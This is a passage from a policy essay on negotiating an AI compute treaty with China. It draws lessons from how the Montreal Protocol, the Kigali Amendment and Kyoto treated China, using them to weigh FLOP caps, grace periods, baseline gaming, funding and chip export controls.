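Self-written limits tend to be lenient, and the American AI company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a recent example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without enough human oversight. He also announced steps that Anthropic would take at once, which Parekh (2026) describes in the newsletter *AI*. The company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next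 one, and it has postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as Anthropic's own wait.

This need not be hypocrisy, because a company that waits alone loses ground to rivals that don't. Governments face the same pressure. Each would pledge a compute limit it could accept even if the others did nothing, and together the pledges would probably come close to what everybody had planned anyway. Judging by its climate record, China would choose a number it was confident of meeting.

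Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, objects to leaving so much to one country. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement will probably be needed. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but he would keep the export controls and considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

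The treaty could combine a common ceiling with national pledges. It could fix one maximum for any single training run and let each country pledge its total number of chips, its spending on safety research or the share of compute it devotes to training. China has accepted national pledges on climate and could present its compute pledge as its own initiative. There is much less reason to expect that it would also accept the ceiling, since nothing in its climate pledges resembles one.

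Two rules would prevent the problems that appeared in the climate pledges. Every pledge should use a baseline year that has already passed, so that no country can raise its baseline. A country should also have to report its results using the method in force when it made the pledge, even if it later adopts a better one.

### FLOP as a weakening unit

All these forms need a unit, and the FLOP used in a training run has become a poorer guide to what a model can do. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report by 机器之心, sets out the argument that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made from company data in December 2026. He argued that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay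 at the frontier without any single run exceeding that amount.

Outsiders had mostly guessed higher. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a speculative figure of about 10^27 FLOP for Claude Mythos, one of the company's strongest models, and notes the lack of reliable estimates. That figure may still be right, since "most" models leaves room for the largest to have used more, as a commenter pointed out on the LessWrong page *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). If specialists cannot tell within a factor of ten how much compute a leading model took, a drafter should not rely on public estimates to set a cap.

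Kaplan's figures most weaken the case for the looser caps. Aguirre's proposed ceiling of 10^27 FLOP is more than ten times what most of these models needed. It would also do little to hold back China. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the Horinger campus could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks, so for models of this size China's main handicap would be its algorithms.

A cap of 10^24 is still a hundred times lower than 10^26 and would bind today. How long it would keep binding depends on the pace of research. At the threefold annual improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, developers could match a present-day 10^26 run within the cap in a little over four years. At tenfold, they would need two.

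Those estimates may be too short, because some algorithms help only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives an invented example in which a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. Developers limited to small training runs would miss much of that gain, and would also find it harder to discover methods that work only above the cap. A low ceiling may therefore last longer than those estimates suggest, though nobody has published the data needed to say how much longer.

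The leading companies are already discussing other units. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts unfamiliar text after the first stage of training. A limit on loss would account for better algorithms, because loss depends on what the model has learned, not on how much compute the developer used. But loss has been changing quickly too. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

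Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), accepts loss as a research tool but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward good results. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its o3 model, yet o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index and GPT-4.5 only 137. A limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers do not pay for low loss. Kaplan would combine loss with tests of the finished model, but nobody can run those tests before training.

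Compute still has an advantage for a treaty between rivals because it depends on physical hardware. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need huge amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A cap on individual training runs would not restrict the experiments that lead to better algorithms, but a limit on a country's total chips would. As FLOP per run becomes a weaker measure, a treaty must rely more on national limits. China's claim to a larger or later allowance would carry more weight under those limits than under a common training ceiling.

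## Setting a later timetable for some countries

A treaty can give poorer countries more time instead of a permanently looser limit. The ozone agreements do this with grace periods, which delay a limit by a fixed time for a given group of countries. They also set binding numerical limits for China, which no climate treaty has done.

### Ten more years under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 first covered CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. The original wording of UNEP's *Article 5* gave a ten-year delay to any developing country that used less than 0.3 kg of the controlled substances per person each year. The delay was meant to let these countries meet their "basic domestic needs".

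A country using the delay had to keep its CFC use at or below 0.3 kg per person until its own cuts began. It then had to measure those cuts from its average use in 1995–1997 or from 0.3 kg per person, whichever was lower. Requiring the lower figure mattered for China, because a baseline of 0.3 kg per person would have allowed it several times what it was using. China's CFC production peaked in 1998 at 55,000 tonnes, or about 0.04 kg per person.

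Once the delay ended, China had the same duty as everyone else. Developed countries had to stop making and using CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, with small exceptions. Kyoto never set a date for China's first limit. A grace period ends on a known date, so nobody has to decide later whether the country has become too rich for the lighter duty. The delay was one of several reasons China accepted these terms, since the Montreal Protocol also offered money through a Multilateral Fund and restricted trade with countries that stayed outside.

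### How China met its deadlines

China joined the protocol in 1991. By 2007 it was the world's largest producer of CFCs and halons, as developed countries had stopped making them for most uses more than a decade earlier. On 1 July 2007 it shut five of its six remaining CFC and halon plants, two and a half years before the deadline, according to the World Bank's *China Closes Ozone Depleting Chemical Plants* (2007). The closures cut its CFC output to about 550 tonnes, a hundredth of the 1998 peak (IIR, *Ozone layer issues*).

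The next deadlines were for HCFCs, which replaced CFCs and do less damage to the ozone layer. UNEP's amended *Article 5* froze developing countries' HCFCs in 2013 at their 2009–2010 average. It then required cuts of 10 per cent in 2015, 35 per cent in 2020 and 67.5 per cent in 2025. In 2030 the allowance falls to zero, apart from an average of 2.5 per cent a year until 2040, mostly for servicing old equipment. Developing countries originally had until 2040, but the parties brought the date forward in 2007, so a grace period can be shortened after countries have accepted it.

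China appears to be on schedule. Its national ozone plan, *中国履行《关于消耗臭氧层物质的蒙特利尔议定书》国家方案（2025—2030年）*, set a 73.2 per cent cut in HCFC use for 2025, more than the treaty requires. The plan set the required 67.5 per cent cut for production, which leaves about 9,460 tonnes when each chemical is weighted by the ozone it destroys. CHEAA, China's household appliance association, reports a 2026 production quota of 151,411 unweighted tonnes, nearly all of it HCFC-22. With the treaty's weights, this is between 8,000 and 9,000 tonnes, which is within the limit.

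By its own count, China has phased out about 628,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances since 1991, more than half of the total for all developing countries, according to the Ministry of Ecology and Environment's official question-and-answer document *生态环境部大气环境司有关负责人就《中国履行〈关于消耗臭氧层物质的蒙特利尔议定书〉国家方案（2025—2030年）》答记者问*. Some Chinese factories illegally made CFC-11 after the 2010 deadline. Even so, China has a better record under the Montreal Protocol's binding deadlines than under the carbon-intensity target it set itself for 2021–2025.

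### The Kigali timetables

HFCs replaced both earlier families of chemicals. They do not harm the ozone layer, but many of them warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In October 2016 the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and added HFCs to the protocol. The treaty text, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), contains these schedules:

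| | Most developed countries | China's group | India's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFC years in the baseline | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Added share of HCFC baseline | 15% | 65% | 65% |
| Freeze at baseline | None | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut | 10% in 2019 | 10% in 2029 | 10% in 2032 |
| Second cut | 40% in 2024 | 30% in 2035 | 20% in 2037 |
| Third cut | 70% in 2029 | 50% in 2040 | 30% in 2042 |
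| Fourth cut | 80% in 2034 | 80% in 2045 | 85% in 2047 |
| Fifth cut | 85% in 2036 | None | None |

*All cuts are measured from the baseline. Russia, Belarus and three Central Asian states have a slightly easier version of the developed-country schedule.*

China's first cut comes ten years after the developed countries' and three years before India's. The final limits are close but no longer identical, because China's group may keep 20 per cent of its baseline and everyone else 15 per cent. The baselines also differ, so countries with the same percentage limit can still have different amounts per person.

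China and India at first opposed the amendment and argued that HFCs belonged in the climate talks. China shifted first, when Xi and Obama agreed at Sunnylands, California, in June 2013 to work together on phasing HFCs down. India made its own proposal in 2015, which delayed the freeze until 2031. By mid-2016 African and Pacific island countries wanted developing countries to freeze around 2021, while China favoured 2025 or 2026. The two freeze dates in the final text, 2024 and 2028, were therefore partly a compromise among developing countries. Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states joined India in the 2028 group.

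Expected growth is the most likely reason China took the earlier track, though the treaty text does not give a reason. China was already the largest producer of HFCs and of the air conditioners that use them, so its use in 2020–2022 would give it a large baseline. Most Indian households did not yet have an air conditioner, so an early baseline would have fixed India's allowance at a low level. The Sunnylands agreement also made it awkward for China to side with the countries that wanted the longest delay.

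China's position on compute is closer to India's position on HFCs in 2016 than to China's own at that time. China has a small share of the world's chips and hopes for rapid growth, so its willingness to accept the earlier HFC timetable is poor evidence that it would accept an early compute baseline.

### China's limits in tonnes

China's HFC baseline is its average for 2020–2022 plus 65 per cent of its HCFC baseline. The added amount leaves room for HFCs to replace the HCFCs that China is giving up at the same time. In its national plan, the Chinese government puts the baseline at 905 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for use and 1,853 million for production. The production figure is about twice as high because China exports so much.

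| From | Share of baseline allowed | Use, million tonnes | Production, million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100% | 905 | 1,853 |
| 2029 | 90% | 815 | 1,668 |
| 2035 | 70% | 634 | 1,297 |
| 2040 | 50% | 453 | 927 |
| 2045 | 20% | 181 | 371 |

The early limits require little of China. *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants*, by the environmental campaign group EIA UK, puts the country's use in 2023 at 769.4 million tonnes, or 85 per cent of the baseline. Use could therefore rise by nearly 18 per cent before reaching the 2024 limit, or by about 45 million tonnes before reaching the 2029 limit. The next cut is not due until 2035.

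### How the baseline rewarded extra output

Chinese producers knew from October 2016 that output in 2020–2022 would determine later allowances. Suppose a country makes one extra tonne in each of those three years. Its baseline rises by one tonne, and so does its allowance in each year from 2024 to 2028. The gain then shrinks with each cut:

5 × 1 + 6 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.5 = 16.4 tonnes

A country that makes three extra tonnes over the baseline years is therefore allowed to make 16.4 more tonnes by the end of 2044, and a fifth of a tonne more every year after that.

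China passed this incentive on to individual companies. The Ministry of Ecology and Environment's draft quota plan for 2024, *2024年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）*, sets a company's quota for most HFCs at its average output of that chemical in 2020–2022. A company that produced more in those years would get a larger share of a market the government was about to restrict.

Securities Times' *配额之争尘埃落定 氟化工产业格局有望重塑* (2023) reports that the companies sold at a loss for three years to win quota. The common coolant R32 cost about 18,000 yuan a tonne to make and sold for 12,000 to 14,000. Juhua, a leading producer, sold 45.67 per cent more HFCs by volume in 2020, but its prices fell by about a third and its annual profit dropped from 899 million yuan to 95 million. Another producer, Yonghe, stopped its R32 lines in late 2022, when it judged that it had sold enough to secure its quota.

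In its explanatory note to the draft 2024 plan for hydrofluorocarbon quotas (*《2024年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）》编制说明*), China's Ministry of Ecology and Environment acknowledged that producers had kept supplies ample during the baseline years to increase their quotas. The ministry also planned to hold back some of the 65 per cent addition in 2024 to avoid further oversupply.

It is less clear how much national output rose, because one company's gain can be another's loss. SMM's *Air conditioning start-up in peak season* (2021), a trade report written during the baseline period, found that Juhua was expanding while its rival Sanmei cut refrigerant production by 6 per cent in the first three quarters of 2020. Some of the growth also met real demand. For example, semiconductor factories helped raise controlled use of HFC-23 from 1,180 tonnes in 2020 to 2,000 in 2022.

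The evidence shows that companies deliberately produced more to gain quota, but not how much of the 905 million tonnes resulted from this. The 65 per cent addition would have created some of the gap that EIA UK found between China's use and its limit even if nobody had inflated output.

### What a ten-year delay would do to a compute cap

China has not publicly asked for a grace period on compute, but it might, because the only binding numerical limits it has accepted in the climate and ozone treaties took effect after a delay. A delay would have very different effects for chips than it did for CFCs. China became the largest producer of CFCs when developed countries gave them up, but every country was about to abandon them. A country that kept adding chips while its rival stopped would gain an economic and military advantage.

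Suppose a treaty freezes the leader's total computing power at R times the follower's, and the follower's grows by a fraction g each year. The follower reaches parity after:

T = ln R / ln(1 + g)

If a cap holds the leader's computing power at R times the follower's starting level, and the follower's grows at a rate of g a year, then after n years the follower has (1 + g)ⁿ / R times as much as the leader. If the leader starts five times ahead and the follower grows by 50 per cent a year, the follower catches up in about four years. After a ten-year delay, it has about 11.5 times as much computing power as the leader.

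The next table repeats the calculation for other growth rates and for a starting ratio of 13.5:1, the estimate based on recent counts of frontier chips.

| Follower's annual growth | Years to parity from 5:1 | Follower's multiple of the leader after ten years | Years to parity from 13.5:1 | Follower's multiple of the leader after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.2 | 1.9 | 11.7 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 11.5 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
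| 100% | 2.3 | 205 | 3.8 | 76 |

Growth of 50 per cent a year is plausible for China. Epoch AI's projection for the Horinger campus implies nearly 60 per cent, though one site may not be typical. Export controls could hold the national rate down, but Beijing would probably try to have them lifted as part of any deal. Under all of these assumptions, the United States would be very unlikely to agree to a ten-year delay, except perhaps if China grew by 25 per cent a year from the wider gap.

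A delay makes even less sense for a ceiling on individual training runs. During a one-year delay, Horinger could complete ten runs of 10^26 FLOP, and Chinese developers would probably overtake any American company that had stopped.

Grace periods are safer for administrative duties. The Kigali Amendment required countries to license trade in HFCs by 2019 but let developing countries delay this until 2021 if they were not ready. A compute treaty could similarly give a country two years to set up a register of data centres, as long as the ceiling on training applied from the first day.

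### Shorter delays and delays that end at a set level

Both sides might accept a shorter delay in applying a cap on total chips. Suppose the leader starts with five times the follower's computing power and is held at that level while the follower grows by 50 per cent a year. The follower would have 45 per cent of the leader's computing power after two years and 68 per cent after three. After five years, it would be 50 per cent ahead.

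These figures depend on a growth rate that nobody can know in advance. If the follower doubled its chips every year instead, a three-year delay would leave it 60 per cent ahead rather than a third behind. Even a one-year delay is long enough to start and finish a large site. Finke cites a frontier data centre that took around four months to build, and a planned gigawatt-scale site that should take twelve.

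Negotiators could instead end the delay when the follower reaches a set level. Suppose the United States and China agree that each may eventually hold 2 million frontier chips. China has about 1.12 million, so it would reach the limit in roughly a year and a half at 50 per cent annual growth and in just over two and a half years at 25 per cent. Faster growth would only end the delay sooner. The Montreal Protocol's limit of 0.3 kg per person is a partial precedent, because it capped countries' use even during the delay.

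A level is harder to verify than a date, since inspectors would have to count chips and decide whether to include those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Finke describes the same problem with conditions for relaxing a cap, where a fixed date is easy to verify but may not match the actual risk. A treaty could end the delay on a stated date or at the agreed level, whichever came first. The date would stop a country from keeping its exemption indefinitely by hiding chips or staying just below the threshold.

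China's conduct in trade and climate talks suggests that Beijing might find a delay that expires automatically easier to accept than a later vote on its status. China would lose a benefit when the delay expired, but it would not have to give up its developing-country status, which van Schaik and colleagues found it guards more closely than the benefits.

### Stockpiling before a baseline year

Chinese chemical companies lost money on each tonne of R32 to get larger quotas. An AI company could use extra chips immediately, so inflating a future baseline might cost it nothing.

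If the same future year applied to both countries, the United States would probably gain more, because its companies can buy more chips. If American holdings doubled every year while China's grew by 50 per cent, a 5:1 ratio would become nearly 9:1 after two years and nearly 12:1 after three.

Kigali set different baseline years for different countries, and copying its approach would favour China. Developed countries' baselines used their HFC use in 2011–2013, which had already passed, while China's baseline years began more than three years after the agreement. Suppose a compute treaty fixed the leader's baseline at its present five units and the follower's at its average in the fourth to sixth years after signature. If the follower's compute grew by 50 per cent a year, its baseline would be about eight units, even if it bought no chips just to raise it.

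Audits would not solve this. China's environment ministry had outside inspectors check every HFC producer's figures for 2020–2022, but the checks could confirm only that companies had made the chemicals, not that anyone had needed them. A ban on new capacity works better if it starts before the baseline years. China barred new HFC capacity only from 2022, the last baseline year, according to a Sanmei employee quoted by Securities Times. By September 2022, capacity for the three main HFCs was about twice their 2021 output.

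The safest baseline is a date before negotiations become public, but for China that would lock in the effect of export controls. China might then ask for something like Kigali's 65 per cent addition, to make up for chips it was not allowed to buy. It has made no such request on record. Negotiators could write the extra allowance into the treaty as a fixed number of chips, so that neither country could increase it by building faster.

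## Offering finance and technology in return for commitments

Other governments can offer a country money or technology to accept a limit, instead of loosening or delaying it. The climate convention promised developing countries both, and made their own performance depend on what they received. The ozone treaty and the Kyoto Protocol each created a scheme that paid China large sums, with very different results. For AI, the most obvious offer would be advanced chips, which a compute cap is also meant to restrict.

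### The bargain in Article 4

Under Article 4.3 of the convention, Annex II countries must provide "new and additional" money to cover the full cost of the reports that developing countries file and the "agreed full incremental costs" of their climate measures. An incremental cost is the extra expense of the cleaner option. If a country needs a power station anyway and the low-carbon design costs $50 million more, that $50 million is the incremental cost. Because these costs must be "agreed", the funding body can dispute the estimate. Article 4.5 is weaker. It requires rich countries to take "all practicable steps" to promote and finance the transfer of clean technology, or access to it.

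Article 4.7 states that how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on" whether developed countries keep their promises on finance and technology. It adds that growth and ending poverty are developing countries' overriding priorities. A lawyer could read "will depend on" as a condition that excuses a country that received no help, or as a prediction that poor countries will do little without help. Neither reading is easy to apply, because the article sets no sum and appoints nobody to judge whether donors have paid enough.

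China has used the clause mainly to protect its legal position. In May 2009, before the Copenhagen conference, it called on developed countries to give 0.5 to 1 per cent of their GDP each year for climate action in developing countries, which would have been roughly $70 billion to $145 billion a year from the United States alone. In January 2010 China sent its carbon-intensity pledge to the UN with a letter saying that the measures were voluntary and that it would carry them out in accordance with the convention, "in particular Article 4, paragraph 7". But it never said how much money the pledge depended on, and it met the target without receiving the amount it had called for. Its later Paris pledges were not conditional on foreign money either.

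Technology was harder to agree on. Developing countries, including China, wanted a fund to buy patents on clean technology and the right to override patents where necessary, as countries can for essential medicines. Donor governments replied that private companies owned the technology and would invest less in research if they expected to lose their patents. They also feared subsidising competitors. In June 2009 the US House of Representatives voted 432 to 0 for a measure opposing any climate treaty that weakened intellectual property rights. In 2010 the parties created bodies to advise on technology but agreed nothing on patents, and the Paris Agreement does not mention intellectual property.

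Chinese companies obtained much of the technology commercially. Goldwind, a turbine maker, licensed German designs and in 2008 bought a controlling stake in Vensys, the German firm that had designed its newer models. China became the world's leading maker of wind turbines and solar panels without the transfers it had demanded. The donors were right to fear competition, though refusing to share patents did little to prevent it. American officials would object to sharing AI technology for the same reason, and more forcefully, because AI has military uses.

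### A fund that paid for closing factories

The Montreal Protocol's payment terms were much more precise. China and India stayed out of the original 1987 treaty, and China called for an international fund before it would join. In June 1990, the parties met in London and created the Multilateral Fund, with a three-year budget of $160 million and another $80 million if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in June 1991. The United States had at first opposed the fund, and the treaty states that the funding arrangement does not prejudice later ones on other environmental problems.

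The fund pays the agreed incremental costs of compliance, such as converting a factory, retraining its workers, retiring equipment early, and buying patents or paying royalties. Paying patent owners avoided the quarrel over intellectual property, since nobody had to override a patent. An executive committee with seven members from developed countries and seven from developing ones approves the spending, and a decision needs a majority in each group.

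China has received well over $1 billion from the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, more than any other country. In 1999 the fund's executive committee agreed to pay it $150 million over about a decade to end CFC production, or roughly $2,700 for each tonne China produced in 1998. In 2013 the committee offered up to $385 million to end China's HCFC production by 2030. The fund paid in instalments after checking that output had fallen, so China could not collect the whole sum and keep its factories open.

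The fund also limited the incentive to build factories just to be paid for closing them. It refused to pay for converting CFC capacity installed after 25 July 1995, and later set similar cut-off dates for HCFCs and HFCs. These rules prevented new plants from qualifying for compensation, but they did not stop Chinese companies from raising HFC output to win quota.

The ozone treaty has a provision similar to Article 4.7, but it also sets out a procedure. A developing country that cannot meet a limit because it has received too little money or technology may notify the other parties, who must consider the matter at their next meeting. Until then, the other parties cannot open non-compliance proceedings against it. The country is therefore protected if donors fail to pay, but it cannot release itself from its obligations.

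### Kyoto's credits and the HFC-23 problem

The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) paid for emission reductions rather than the costs of achieving them. A project in a developing country earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent in other gases, that it kept out of the atmosphere. Companies and governments in developed countries bought the credits and counted them toward their emissions targets. Chinese projects had earned about 60 per cent of all credits by the end of 2012.

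The most lucrative projects destroyed HFC-23, a gas that factories produce unintentionally when they make the coolant HCFC-22. A tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If a factory's by-product was 3 per cent of its HCFC-22 output, each tonne of coolant yielded 30 kilograms of HFC-23, and burning it earned:

0.03 × 11,700 = 351 credits

At $10 a credit, destroying the HFC-23 produced with each tonne of the coolant HCFC-22 earned $3,510, while the coolant sold for about $1,000 to $2,000 a tonne. Burning the HFC-23 cost well under a dollar per credit. The Chinese government took 65 per cent of the revenue from such projects, but the remaining $1,230 or so could still rival the price of the coolant. A factory could therefore profit from making HCFC-22 that nobody needed in order to destroy the waste gas. It also had a reason not to improve a process that produced too much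 HFC-23, because halving the waste would halve its income from credits.

The CDM's administrators had foreseen part of this problem, so they allowed only factories with several years of production before 2005 to take part, and capped credits using past output and a waste rate of no more than 3 per cent. Monitoring data later suggested that some factories adjusted their output or waste to earn as many credits as the cap allowed. In 2011 the administrators cut the permitted waste rate to 1 per cent. The European Union, the main buyer, barred HFC-23 credits from its carbon market starting in 2013.

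Nineteen factories, eleven of them in China, earned roughly half of all credits in the Clean Development Mechanism's early years by destroying HFC-23. Buyers paid many times what the destruction cost because the price of a credit depended on demand in Europe. A fund covering only incremental costs could have paid for destroying the same gas with a small fraction of the money. The Kigali Amendment later required its parties to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable.

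| | Multilateral Fund | Clean Development Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| What it paid for | Agreed extra cost of meeting a limit | Each tonne of emissions avoided |
| China's own obligation | Binding phase-out of listed chemicals | No emission limit |
| Who set the payment | A committee split equally between rich and developing countries | The carbon market |
| Main safeguard against abuse | No money for factories built after a cut-off date | Credits capped by past output and waste rate |

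The CDM also secured no commitment from China. Only countries without a Kyoto target could host its projects, so China would have lost this income if it had accepted one. Payments under a compute treaty could create bad incentives too. If members paid China a market price for every chip it retired, a company might buy cheap chips just to retire them. Payments should cover documented costs, exclude chips bought after a past date, and go only to countries that have accepted the cap.

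### The ozone treaty's penalty for staying out

The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that did not join. Members could not import the original controlled chemicals from non-members from 1990, or export them to non-members from 1993. They also agreed to ban imports from non-members of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. Members could exempt a non-member from the bans if they found that it fully complied with the treaty's limits. For China, which hoped to export household appliances, staying out meant losing both the fund's money and part of its future market.

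Nobody can say how much each incentive contributed, because China joined after both were in place. But both encouraged China to join, since by joining it could obtain the money and avoid the penalty.

American chip controls apply to China whatever it promises about AI safety, so joining a compute treaty would not lift them unless the treaty provided for it. A new ban on selling chips to non-members would add little pressure on Beijing, since the controls already deny it the best chips. The ban could matter more to the Gulf states, which depend on imported chips and have much more to lose.

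### American controls after November 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has repeatedly changed what it will license. To comply with the controls, Nvidia designed the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the H200's computing speed. The US government required a licence to sell it to China in April 2025, promised in July to grant licences, and arranged in August to take 15 per cent of the revenue. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it.

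President Trump then made a much better offer, saying in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200, though not its newer Blackwell chips, to approved Chinese customers. The following month the US government began to consider licences case by case. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and imposed a 25 per cent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

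A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tightened access to rented computing. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, says the rule aims to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to avoid existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also covers chips already abroad if the data centre later changes their use.

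The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, these would need about 39 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. A Chinese company could therefore train a model at the strictest proposed cap without crossing the threshold, but it would need more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. Linked data centres count together, which makes it harder to split a large run between sites.

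Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Chinese companies could therefore lose access to the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents they use through foreign clouds. Sellers also need licences to supply advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to qualifying American-owned customers. Indonesia and Brazil signed the founding agreement of WAICO, China's new AI organisation, in July. The United States could offer both countries easier licensing in return for joining a compute treaty, much as countries that joined the ozone treaty gained open trade.

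### Beijing's restraint on buying chips

China has accepted far fewer H200s than the United States was prepared to sell. None had reportedly reached the country by the May 2026 summit because China limited purchases, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed*. In July, Chinese officials told leading AI companies that they could buy some if they specified how many they needed and why, but the total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

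The first deliveries arrived in August under case-by-case import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China. By November around 600,000 chips were in Hong Kong. AsiaOne reports that they were waiting for Beijing to approve large-scale imports.

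| H200 chips | Number |
|---|---|
| American licences, if all ten companies had the full allowance | Up to 1 million |
| Total that Beijing was considering in July | Possibly under 200,000 |
| Stored in Hong Kong in November | About 600,000 |
| Obtained by each of several large internet companies | About 10,000 |

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending on 25 October, but its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that it had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. American rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Beijing appears to be the main obstacle for the chips already there.

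Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute attributes China's caution to a dispute inside its government. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of expert comments on the May summit, she writes that AI companies want the chips because domestic ones cannot yet replace them for some work, while security officials would tolerate them only temporarily. Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS, an American think tank, adds that buying H200s makes China depend on Taiwan, where TSMC manufactures them, and that this is politically harder to accept than depending on Nvidia. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) likewise reports that analysts think the July decision was meant to ease a training bottleneck temporarily while China continued to pursue self-sufficiency.

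### Whether chips could buy a commitment

China has not publicly offered to accept a compute limit in exchange for chips. Beijing has declined large numbers of H200s when it had to give only money in return, which suggests that offering finished chips of that class would gain little. A government that will not approve imports without conditions seems unlikely to accept a cap to get them. This inference rests on one model of chip, and Blackwell chips might be more tempting. A severe shortage of computing power could also strengthen the officials who favour imports.

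The stronger offer would be help with making chips. The Multilateral Fund paid to convert factories so that China could make substitute coolants itself instead of relying permanently on a foreign supply. The equivalent for AI would be lithography machines, high-bandwidth memory or the technology to produce them. These would advance China's self-sufficiency and benefit Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. Beijing would presumably value them more than H200s, but the United States would be giving away its main advantage and could not take the knowledge back if China left the treaty.

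Opponents of the controls, such as Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, have argued that restricting sales speeds up Chinese chipmaking. If they are right, chips lose value as a bargaining tool each year that Washington withholds them. Selling the chips freely has a similar weakness, because the promise of more is worth less once China has enough to meet its needs. An offer tied to a treaty would therefore work best if the chips arrived in instalments, after inspections, as the ozone money did.

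Neither government can easily trust the other to keep such a bargain. Washington reversed itself on the H20 within a few months, and Beijing approved H200 purchases and then withheld most of them. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders' November meeting left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. If the bargain includes chips, the treaty needs to specify their number and delivery dates so that the United States cannot quietly cancel them by changing its licensing policy.

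Judging by its 2010 letter, China might also ask for a clause like Article 4.7 that makes its limits depend on the deliveries. A drafter should refuse to apply such a clause to the training ceiling, because a hostile vote in the US Congress could then stop the chips and free China to train without limit. The ozone treaty's procedure is a better model, provided that late deliveries can postpone only administrative duties and the ceiling stays in force.

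### Whether supplying chips defeats the cap

Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP on each training run, extra chips would not allow China to train a larger model legally. They would become a danger if China broke or left the agreement. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have roughly the same peak speed as 600,000 H100s, more than seven times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus. Working together at 40 per cent of peak speed, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about five days and one of 10^27 FLOP in about seven weeks.

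If the treaty limits total chips, compensating China with new chips would add to the stock that the treaty is meant to hold down or reduce. The United States could instead transfer chips that it would have to give up anyway. If each country could hold 2 million frontier chips, for example, the United States would have to remove about 13 million from use, and China would have room for 880,000 more. The stock in Hong Kong would fill about two-thirds of that room, and the rest could come from American data centres.

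Even this exchange would weaken the treaty if inspectors could not find the chips afterwards. Handing over hardware also gives China a permanent benefit for a promise it can withdraw. The Multilateral Fund ran a smaller risk, because a country that had demolished its CFC plant and adapted its factories to substitutes could not cheaply return to CFCs.

The clearest use for money is to cover the extra cost of compliance. Members could pay for tamper-resistant meters, a national register of data centres and the time sites lose during inspections. Such payments would follow the ozone model without adding computing power. They would probably be too small to persuade China to join, given its wealth, but they might matter to poorer members.

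### Substitutes for chips

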